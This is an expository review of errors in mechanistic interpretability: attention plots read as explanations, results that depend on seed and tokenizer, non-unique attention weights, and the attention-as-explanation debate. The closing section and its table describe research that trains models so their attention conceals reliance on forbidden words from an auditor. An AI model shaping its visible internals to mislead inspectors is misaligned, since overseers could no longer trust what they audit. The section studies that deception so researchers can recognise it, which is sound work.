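# Common methodological errors in mechanistic interpretability: over-read attention patterns and results that change with seed and tokenizer

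## Attention heads, seeds, tokenizers and the claims made about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained neural network produce a given output, and by what steps. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind GPT and Llama, and much of it focuses on one of their components, the attention head.

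Two errors recur in mechanistic interpretability. The first is to find a striking pattern in the table of numbers that records which words an attention head draws on, and conclude that the head decides the model's answer. The second is to study one trained model, one sample of prompts or one way of splitting text into tokens, and report the result as a fact about language models in general. Both errors are easy to make because the underlying observation is usually correct. The head does put most of its weight on the word in question, and the result does hold for the model the researchers studied. But the published claim doesn't follow from the observation, and understanding why requires knowing how a transformer produces an output.

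### One sentence through a transformer

Most readers would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does the same. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used similar sentences to trace how the model picks the right name, and researchers still use the task as a benchmark.

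A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The example sentence has fourteen tokens, thirteen words and a comma. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through its layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one feed-forward layer. Each of these components adds its output to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but supplies every component's input. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, so only the attention heads carry information from one position to another. Without them, "Mary", the second token,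 could not affect the model's prediction at the fourteenth.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary of about 50,000. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. For the sentence about the drink, the informative number is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences. In a sentence with that difference, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

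How well the model does the task depends on how it is scored. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of those sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. Part of the gap between 99.3% and 79.7% presumably comes from the scoring, since it is easier to beat one other name than every other token in the vocabulary.

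### Where a head reads and what it writes

An attention head performs two operations, which Elhage and colleagues showed are separable. One determines where the head reads. At each position, the head computes a query vector and a key vector from the residual stream. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The attention pattern is the table of all these weights for one input.

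An attention head computes a value vector at each source position, averages these vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The query and key matrices determine the attention weights, while the separate value and output matrices determine what information the head takes from each position.

The same work illustrates this separation with a thought experiment in which one runs a model, stores every attention pattern, and runs the model again using the stored patterns instead of computing new ones. In the simplified models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which have no feed-forward layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Swapping in different value and output matrices at this point would change the logits, even though the attention patterns stayed the same.

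In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues found three heads that attend strongly to the name "Mary" at the final token, "to", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise its logit relative to John's. They called these Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, in layer.head notation). Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the names in the same way but lower Mary's logit relative to John's. These Negative Name Mover Heads otherwise have all the properties of Name Mover Heads. Someone who looked only at the attention patterns would credit all five heads with the answer, although two of them make it less likely.

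The plainest form of over-reading attention is inferring what a head does from its attention pattern alone. The attention weight determines a source token's share of the weighted sum, but the direction and size of the token's effect also depend on the value and output matrices. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, complain that methods for finding circuits "make sweeping statements" about what particular heads do based on their attention patterns.

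### Terms for tests and results

Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. In ablation, they replace the component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input, and measure the change in the model's output. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, they could take a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names, none of which is the clear answer, and insert it while the model processes the sentence about Mary and John. If the logit difference drops, the head's normal output had been increasing it.

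A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. The team ablated only the other heads, leaving the feed-forward layers intact, and the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the Negative Name Mover Heads and several others, came at least as close. A task can therefore have more than one faithful circuit, and researchers need a way to measure how similar two of them are.

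The usual measure of overlap between two sets is the Jaccard index, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) lists the heads its procedure selected under different seeds. In the setting with a random element, seed 0 gave eight heads and seed 2 gave six. The two lists share five heads and contain nine different heads in total, so the index is 5/9, or about 0.56. The other two pairs of seeds scored 6/9 and 6/7. In the three deterministic settings, all five seeds gave the same set.

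An overlap of 0.56 is large compared with chance, but low enough to cast doubt on there being a single correct list. The head numbers on those lists imply a model with at least 315 heads, and two random sets of eight and six heads out of 315 would usually share none. A matched control is a comparison with random sets of the same size, often from the same layers and under the same test.

### Four claims about one head

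Researchers often run together four claims about a head like 9.9, and each takes more evidence than the one before.

*The head attends to "Mary".* This needs only the attention pattern, preferably over many prompts.

*A classifier can decode "Mary" from the head's output.* To test this claim, researchers must collect the head's output vectors over many sentences, train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the name from them, and test it on new sentences. They also need a control to check whether the probe has learned the task itself instead of reading the name from the vectors. A positive result means that the information is present, but not that any later part of the model uses it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that researchers who study hidden reasoning steps in language models tend to confuse the presence of information with its use.

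The claim that removing a head changes the model's answer requires an ablation, because observation alone can't establish it. The replacement value and the set of prompts need to be stated, since the result holds only for those. A small effect doesn't prove that a head is unimportant. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

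The claim that a head copies names into the output describes a computation, and it has to hold beyond the prompts that suggested it. The team tested it in two ways. First, they compared each head's attention to a name with how strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. Second, they tested copying without using the attention pattern. They passed the residual stream at a name's position through a head's value and output matrices, as though the head had attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was in over 95% of samples for the Name Mover Heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

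That is good evidence about what the head writes, which an attention plot doesn't show. The same team acknowledges that, for lack of time, it skipped comparable checks on two other groups of heads in the circuit, so a single diagram can include claims of different strength.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank such claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in the same case had something been different. Attention plots and probes are on the association rung, and ablation and patching are on the intervention rung. Verbs like "performs", "computes" and "encodes" belong on the counterfactual rung, since readers can take them to mean that the component is necessary or that no other component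 does the job. Going from an attention plot to "this head performs X" therefore skips from the first rung to the third. The fourfold division used here splits the association rung in two, because attention concerns what a head reads and decoding concerns what it writes.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to count such jumps. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% of the claims with a valid score used language that could carry a stronger meaning than the method supports, and 12.4% were two rungs too high. Language models annotated the claims and scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". Excusing conventions such as the definite article in "the circuit" lowers the 53.5% figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues rightly warn against citing the figure as proof that the findings are unreliable, because it measures only wording. It does suggest that readers should routinely check whether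 the method supports the verb.

### Three things called "seed"

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, so a published seed lets others repeat a run exactly. In interpretability research, "seed" can refer to any of three sources of randomness.

The training seed fixes a model's initial weights and, in many setups, the order of its training data, so changing the seed produces a different model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open models. Across training seeds, these heads tended to emerge at about the same time, around 1,000 training steps, but their locations in the model varied. The claim that such heads form early in training therefore generalizes across these models much better than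 a claim that one sits in layer 3.

The dictionary seed is the seed used to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a model's activations to break them down into readable features. Changing this seed leaves the model itself unchanged. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only this seed and found that only 30% of the features for Meta's Llama 3 8B appeared under both seeds.

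The sampling seed determines which prompts researchers use to analyse a fixed model. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A different seed gives different sentences and slightly different averages, so a head just above the threshold for inclusion in a circuit may fall just below it.

"Stable across five seeds" means little unless the reader knows what the seeds controlled. Sampling new prompts takes minutes of computing, training a new autoencoder takes longer, and training a new language model may be infeasible, so it is tempting to vary only the prompts. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), one seed sets both the autoencoder's initial weights and the text samples for training and evaluation. The results were much the same under two seeds, so this did little harm.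 If they had differed, nobody could have told whether the weights or the samples were responsible.

### One number, two tokenizers

Tokenizers differ most visibly in how they split numbers. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits 8302080, an example from *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), into groups of up to three digits from the left, giving 830, 208 and 0. The last token of a number split this way may hold one, two or three digits, and appending a digit to the number multiplies the value that "830" represents by ten. Llama 2's tokenizer splits the same number into seven single digits, so the last token of a whole number is always its units digit. A head that attends to "the units digit" in Llama 2 may therefore have no exact counterpart in a model that groups digits.

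The direction of grouping also matters. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) groups digits from the right, so 13215 becomes 13 and 215, whereas grouping from the left would give 132 and 15. The scheme can also change within a model family. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models used single-digit tokens, as Qwen models do, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one to three digits.

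*Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that a finding can depend on the tokenizer. The experiment trained models to add six-digit numbers using two tokenizers, one that split each number into two three-digit tokens and one that made most numbers a single token. With the three-digit tokenizer, the model learned a periodic representation, from which a probe could recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. It learned no such structure with the six-digit tokenizer. A researcher who had tried only the three-digit version might have over-generalised and reported that models trained on addition represent numbers periodically.

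Tokenizers can also split names. Elhage and colleagues point out that a tokenizer may keep "Ralph" whole after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. If names are split, attention to a name can cover two positions, and a logit difference at the next token compares only the names' first pieces. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using only single-token names.

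## What the mathematics of attention says about reading attention weights

An attention head multiplies the attention weight for each source position by the vector that the head writes for that position. An attention plot shows only the weights, not the vectors.

### From an attention weight to a logit difference

Let i be the position where a head writes and j a position where it reads. Write xⱼ for the residual-stream vector at j, Aᵢⱼ for the attention weight that i gives to j, and W_V and W_O for the head's value and output matrices. Leaving out bias terms, the head adds this vector at position i:

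hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

Once the attention weights are fixed, the remaining steps are linear, so we can multiply by W_V and W_O first and apply the weights last. Each source position j then has its own vector, xⱼ W_V W_O, and the attention weight only scales it.

The model's last matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding direction. A token's logit is the dot product of that direction with the final residual stream. For the sentence about Mary and John, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference is therefore

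hᵢ · (u_Mary − u_John) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ, where pⱼ = (xⱼ W_V W_O) · (u_Mary − u_John).

pⱼ is the projection of the written vector onto the difference between the two unembedding directions. It measures how far that vector would shift the model's output towards "Mary" and away from "John" if its attention weight were 1.

GPT-2 rescales the residual stream just before the last multiplication, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Researchers usually take this factor from the actual run and treat it as a constant. The direct contributions of all the components and of the original token vector then add up to the model's logit difference, apart from bias terms. But a head's direct contribution doesn't exactly equal the effect of removing the head, because removing it would also change the factor.

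Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose written vector projects to 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a position whose written vector projects to 3.0. The first position contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second contributes 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30, so more than three quarters of the head's direct contribution comes from the position that gets a tenth of its attention. The contribution of 0.30 multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 1.35, and the contribution of 0.09 multiplies them by about 1.09.

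The formula also shows that a head's weights on the same source position can be safely compared across destinations. Elhage and colleagues point out that, once the weight is given, a source position's effect doesn't depend on which destination receives it. If a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.6 at one destination and 0.3 at another, it writes exactly twice as much of the same vector at the first. When comparing two source positions at a single destination, a larger weight doesn't guarantee a larger effect, because the head writes a different vector for each source. Yet people make this comparison when they pick out the brightest cell in a row of an attention plot.

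### Short vectors and wrong directions

A projection can be small because the written vector is short or because it points in an irrelevant direction. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the lengths (norms) of the written vectors in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. They recorded these lengths and the attention weights for every head on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.

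For an average head, the spread in lengths was modest, typically from 0.78 to 1.22 times their mean. For ordinary words, the length was almost unrelated to the weight, with a rank correlation of −0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was much stronger, at −0.69, for the separator token that follows each paragraph in BERT's input. Heads that gave the separator a lot of attention tended to write a very short vector for it. The correlation was −0.34 for the token that marks the start of the input and −0.25 for commas and full stops.

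The softmax helps explain this cancellation. A head's weights must sum to 1, so the head can't give every position zero weight when a passage contains nothing useful to it. It can, however, put its weight on a position whose written vector is close to zero, called an attention sink. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT uses the separator this way, after finding that changes to the attention on separators had little effect on the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues completed the explanation by showing that the separator's written vectors are short. In models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2, the sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. The correlations above are for BERT, though, and may not hold for these models.

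BERT also reduces the influence of common words, mostly by writing shorter vectors for them, which an attention plot doesn't show. Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its written vector, but only 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. Without punctuation and special tokens, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so attention weight reflects frequency a little, but vector length reflects it far more.

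A vector's direction matters as well as its length, because a long vector may have no effect on the choice being studied. For example, a head might raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" by two each. This could be important for making the model output a name, but it wouldn't change the difference between the two logits. Researchers who measure only the logit difference would miss this effect, and those who look only at the attention plot might conclude that the head determines which name the model outputs.

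The written vector can also point against the answer, as in the Negative Name Mover Heads. With a projection of −2.0, an attention weight of 0.9 lowers the logit difference by 1.8, and a larger weight lowers it further. Elhage and colleagues describe other heads that attend mostly to their own position and have value and output matrices that tend to reverse what they read. They suggest only tentatively that these heads may erase information that earlier layers wrote. If so, a large weight in such a head means that the information is being removed.

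### What a position contains, and what happens next

An attention plot labels each position with a word, but attention heads operate on the residual-stream vectors at those positions. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "John" contains much more information than the word itself.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much the vector at each position in BERT depends on that position's own input token. At each layer, they calculated how sensitive the vector was to small changes in each input token and converted the results into shares. The median share of the position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. That token was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two, another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

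Yet the original word remained easy to recover. A linear map, followed by a search for the nearest token in the same sentence, identified 93% of the input tokens from BERT's last layer. So the claim "this head attends to John's position" can be accurate, and a probe might well find "John" there, even when the part of the vector that the head uses came from another word.

In GPT-2, each position can mix in information only from itself and earlier positions, so later positions have more to draw on. In the example sentence, "Mary" is the second token, so its vector can contain information only about "When" and "Mary". The second "John" is the tenth token, so its vector can include the fact that "John" has occurred before, which the model needs to answer "Mary".

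The direct contribution is also incomplete, because it leaves out the head's effects through later components. Elhage and colleagues distinguish between effects on a later head's queries, keys and values. Changes to the queries or keys alter where the later head attends, and changes to the values alter what information it moves.

The best-known example of one attention head using another's output is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If a text mentions "Anna Berg" and later reaches "Anna" again, the induction head raises the logit of "Berg". It can do this because an earlier head, at the position of "Berg", attended to the previous token and recorded that it was "Anna". The induction head uses that record to find "Berg". The earlier head wrote the record at a different position from the one where the model makes its prediction, so its direct contribution to that prediction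 is exactly zero, even though the induction head relies on it. The earlier head's attention pattern shows only that it attends to the previous token, not what the record is used for.

Feed-forward layers add a further difficulty because they are non-linear, so the effect of a vector that a head writes to the residual stream depends on what else is in the stream. Elhage and colleagues called the lack of these layers in most of their models a major weakness of their work. The formula for a head's output still holds in a full model, but there is no longer a simple rule for getting from that output to the final answer.

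### Different weights, same output

The problems so far concern what a weight leaves out. Brunner and colleagues raised the more basic problem that the weights themselves may be partly arbitrary.

If a head has one-dimensional value vectors and three source positions with values 1, 2 and 3, attention weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. The middle position is by far the most attended in the first pattern and the least attended in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number. The second pattern differs from the first by (0.3, −0.6, 0.3). These changes sum to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by the values.

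Brunner and colleagues proved that such changes exist whenever the number of positions exceeds the number of value dimensions by more than one. An alternative set of weights must reproduce the output in every value dimension and sum to 1. With n positions and d value dimensions, that makes d + 1 conditions on n weights, which leaves at least n − d − 1 directions in which the weights can move. The weights must also stay non-negative, but softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed.

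How far the alternative weights can differ from the original depends on the pattern. If nearly all the weight sits on one position, the others are already close to zero and can't fall much further, so the alternatives may hardly differ from the original. The argument therefore applies least to sharply peaked patterns, which are the ones that draw researchers' interest.

Prompt length also matters. Heads in BERT-base and GPT-2 small have 64 value dimensions, so the proof applies to prompts of 66 tokens or more. At 512 tokens, the attention weights can vary in at least 447 independent directions without changing the head's output. The example sentence has only fourteen tokens, so the output determines the weights uniquely unless some of the value vectors are combinations of others.

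A trained model still computes only one attention pattern for any given input. The proof is about inferring the weights from the output, and it implies that part of a long attention pattern may have no effect on anything that follows.

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the component of the weights that the value and output matrices cancel. In the three-position example, both patterns have the same effective attention, roughly (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). It reproduces the output of 2, but its entries sum to 0.86 instead of 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they don't show what share of its attention a head gives to each token. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, efficient attention, which is also unique but remains a probability distribution.

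On BERT, effective attention and raw attention were identical for passages of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as passages grew longer. The large peak on separators in the middle layers appeared in raw attention but not in effective attention. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that separators have short vectors, so attention to them has little effect on the output.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, replied that the proof allows alternative attention patterns that no head could produce. A head computes its weights from a table of query-key scores. If the keys have 64 dimensions, that table can have at most 64 linearly independent rows, however long the text is, so an alternative pattern counts only if such a table could produce it.

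They tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, using a small transformer trained to classify sentiment. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative patterns that met Brunner's conditions and calculated the scores that would produce them. Every resulting table of scores had more independent rows than the head could generate.

The objection is good, but the experiment can't settle it, because a randomly chosen table will almost never satisfy such a restriction, even if infinitely many tables do. The result shows that typical alternatives are out of reach, but not that all of them are. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that the weights are more identifiable than Brunner's proof suggests, and they still consider the weights prone to non-uniqueness.

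The proposed remedy is to change the model. Smaller keys restrict the possible attention patterns further, and larger value vectors leave fewer ways to change the weights without changing the output. With 512 value dimensions instead of 64, the weights were unique for film reviews of up to about 380 tokens. Neither change hurt accuracy on ten text-classification datasets as long as the keys were small. But the tests used single-layer models on fairly easy tasks, and the remedy doesn't help with analysing an existing model.

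### What a proof about brackets adds

The argument about free directions keeps the value vectors fixed and varies the attention weights. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) let everything vary. They asked what different models that solve the same task must have in common, and whether they must share an attention pattern.

The task is the bounded Dyck language, the set of correctly nested bracket strings up to some maximum depth. The string "( [ ] )" belongs to it, while "( [ ) ]" doesn't. To know which brackets may come next, a model needs only the current depth and the type of the last bracket still open. A programmer would keep a stack of open brackets, so an analyst might look for a head that attends to the last open one and take it as evidence that the model has learned to use a stack.

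The main theorem covers two-layer transformers with a squared-error loss. It assumes a minimal first layer, whose output at each position encodes only the bracket's type and depth, and constrains what the second layer can do. The proof uses an idea from the pumping lemma, a standard tool for reasoning about repeated segments in formal languages. Inserting any number of matched pairs such as "( )" into a string leaves the permitted continuations unchanged. If each pair made a net contribution to the second layer's output, enough pairs would outweigh the rest of the string. In a model that is optimal at every length, the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket must therefore cancel. A companion theorem gives an approximate version for models close to optimal.

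Each of those contributions is an attention weight multiplied by a vector. A head could give the opening bracket twice the weight of the closing one and still meet the condition if the closing bracket's vector is twice as long. Many attention patterns can therefore meet the condition, even uniform attention, where every position gets the same weight and the plot shows no structure. Wen and colleagues say that a single layer's pattern can be "nearly randomized" while the model still solves the task.

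Another theorem supports a similar point about weight matrices. In a sufficiently large transformer with random weights, setting some of the weights to zero is, with high probability, enough to approximate any given smaller transformer. Anyone who inspected one matrix from the result would see random numbers and zeros, whatever the model as a whole computed.

To test whether training ever finds such constructions, Wen and colleagues trained models from 40 random initialisations. Attention patterns varied widely among the models that had learned the task.

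The result, which is about small models and an artificial language, shows that an attention pattern can be uninformative. It doesn't establish how often this happens in a model like GPT-2, or rule out heads whose patterns accurately reflect what they do. It is a criticism of the "myopic" method of the title, which infers the algorithm from one component. Someone who looked at the attention weights and the value vectors together could see matched brackets cancelling out, which is much closer to how these models solve the task than their attention patterns alone.

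### Repairs and their limits

Most attempts to improve on raw attention weights put back something that the weights leave out. The simplest is norm-weighted attention, proposed by Kobayashi and colleagues, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. A separator with a large weight and a tiny vector therefore gets a low score. In their tests on a German-to-English translation model, this measure matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights alone. But a length is never negative, so the score doesn't show whether a vector supports the answer or opposes it.

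Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, accounts for how tokens mix across layers. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, so if position C attends to B, and B attended to A in an earlier layer, it assigns part of C's attention to A. The residual stream also carries each position's existing content forward, and rollout allows for this by assuming that attention and existing content always contribute equally.

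That assumption can change the scores substantially. Suppose C attends to B with weight 0.8 in the second layer, and B attends to A with weight 0.5 in the first. With equal shares, the route from A through B to C scores (0.5 × 0.5) × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.10. If attention accounted for only 20% of each layer's output, the same route would score (0.2 × 0.5) × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.016. The 20% is invented for illustration, but equal shares do overstate the contribution from other positions. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) reports that this contribution is well below one half. Rollout also starts from raw weights, so attention sinks keep their inflated scores.

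*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces value zeroing, which intervenes in the model instead of adjusting the attention weights. To measure how much position i depends on position j in a given layer, it sets the value vector at j to zero in every head of that layer and recomputes the layer's output at i. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original. Queries and keys are unchanged, so the attention pattern stays the same. The output is measured after the feed-forward sublayer, so the score includes the effects of that sublayer, the residual stream and normalisation.

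| Measure | What it adds to the raw weight | What it still omits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-weighted attention | Length of the written vector | Its direction, and all later processing |
| Attention rollout | Routes through intermediate positions and layers | Value vectors and feed-forward layers; the true share of attention in each layer |
| Value zeroing | Value vectors, residual stream, normalisation and the feed-forward layer | Effects on a particular answer, later layers, and the separate roles of heads |
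| Direct contribution | Length and direction of the written vector, relative to a particular answer | Everything that later components do with it |

The test of value zeroing used sentences in which one word determines the form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". With the verb hidden, BERT chose the right form in 96% of such cases, so it presumably relied on the word that determines it. Raw attention weights from the hidden position were a worse guide to that word than random scores. Norm-weighted attention was much better, and value zeroing was best.

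An extended version of the norm-based measure added the residual stream and normalisation but not the feed-forward layer. Its scores suggested that BERT made almost no use of the deciding words. A more complete measure can evidently be less accurate than a simpler one if it omits a component that offsets the ones it includes. This matters because the field has tended to add components one at a time, as shown by the list of methods in the conference tutorial *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024).

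The grammar test has a weakness too, because it rewards a measure for giving the deciding word a high score in every layer, while BERT might move the information in only one or two layers, or through another position. A high score in every layer could then be an overestimate. Value zeroing, like other forms of ablation, uses a vector of zeros that may be unlike anything the layer processed in training. It also measures how far a position's output moves but not in which direction, so it doesn't show whether the change made "do" more or less likely.

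## Experiments that compare attention patterns with effects on the output

A large attention weight can have a small effect on the output. Researchers test how often this happens in trained models by changing the weights or removing whole heads, then measuring how much the prediction changes.

### The dispute over recurrent models

In 2019 and 2020, language-processing researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. Each text therefore has one set of attention weights, which researchers often displayed as a heatmap over the words.

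Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention heatmaps are misleading. If attention weights explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. Jain and Wallace checked both on tasks that included film reviews, news, hospital records and question answering.

"Attention is not Explanation" ranks the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input. It compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With a BiLSTM, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. With a layer that processes each word separately in place of the BiLSTM, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Agreement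 is probably lower with the BiLSTM because its hidden state for one word also contains information about the others, so the weight a heatmap shows for that word applies to a mixture of words.

Next, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and in many texts the typical change in the prediction was small, even where one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured this difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69, and it was often close to the maximum. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the same score. The clearest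 exception was the records of patients whom the model classed as diabetic. A few words in these records strongly indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested how attention weights affect a model's output by erasing them. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes, and some applied their last attention layer to whole sentences. The researchers set one weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the model's final layer again. In the recurrent sentence-level models, erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the predicted class.

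That figure is weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because the most-attended sentence can be informative and still dispensable. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. Their test of rankings provides stronger evidence. They erased items in order of attention weight until the class changed, then did the same in order of gradient. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order changed the class with fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, attention generally did as well as the gradient or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result for words processed separately.

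### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that the correlations were weak but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights one text at a time, ignoring the part of the model that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any single model would produce those weights. Alternatives were also easy to find, because an IMDb film review averages 179 tokens and the model reduces their weighted sum to one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

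"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The simplest is to fix all the attention weights at the same value and retrain the model. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. The paper dropped both datasets, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention varies without manipulation by training eight models that differed only in their training seed. On short film-review sentences, the attention weights were similar across seeds. On the records of patients without diabetes, they varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace seemed much less surprising. Researchers need a baseline of this kind to judge whether a divergence is large.

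Another test used the BiLSTM's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word on its own. On IMDb reviews, this network scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, and the order was the same on the other three datasets. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this test doesn't show whether the BiLSTM relied on those words for its own predictions.

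Finally, they trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while making their attention as different from the original's as possible. On IMDb, one such model reached a divergence of 0.405 with an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902. Imitation became less exact as the divergence grew. The earlier search, which treated each text separately, had greatly exaggerated how freely attention can vary. But the objection that no real model would produce the alternative weights no longer held.

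When Wiegreffe and Pinter put these adversarial weights into the simpler network, it did badly on three of the four datasets. They concluded that ordinary training gives attention weights a property that an adversary can't easily reproduce. But their IMDb result also supports the opposing view, because it shows that a model can predict well while its attention weights are a poor guide to the words that matter. At the setting they used for this test, the adversarial model scored 0.905, but its weights lowered the simpler network's score to 0.700, well below the score with uniform weights.

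Wiegreffe and Pinter ended by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its prediction. They argued that heatmaps may well be plausible, but that researchers looking for the one faithful explanation should be wary of them.

### Attention trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether someone could hide a model's reliance on certain words from an auditor who inspects its attention. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

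penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength, and the table gives results for λ = 0.1. In the film-review task, every word of the review was forbidden, and only an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia was permitted. For BERT, attention means the largest amount that any head gave from the classification token.

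| Task and model | Attention on forbidden words, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy with those words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from pronouns, BiLSTM | 96.8% → below 0.000001% | 100% → 100% | 63.3% |
| Physician or surgeon, BiLSTM | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Physician or surgeon, BERT | 99.7% → below 0.001% | 97.2% → 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Film review, BERT | 96.2% → below 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.7% | 50.4% |
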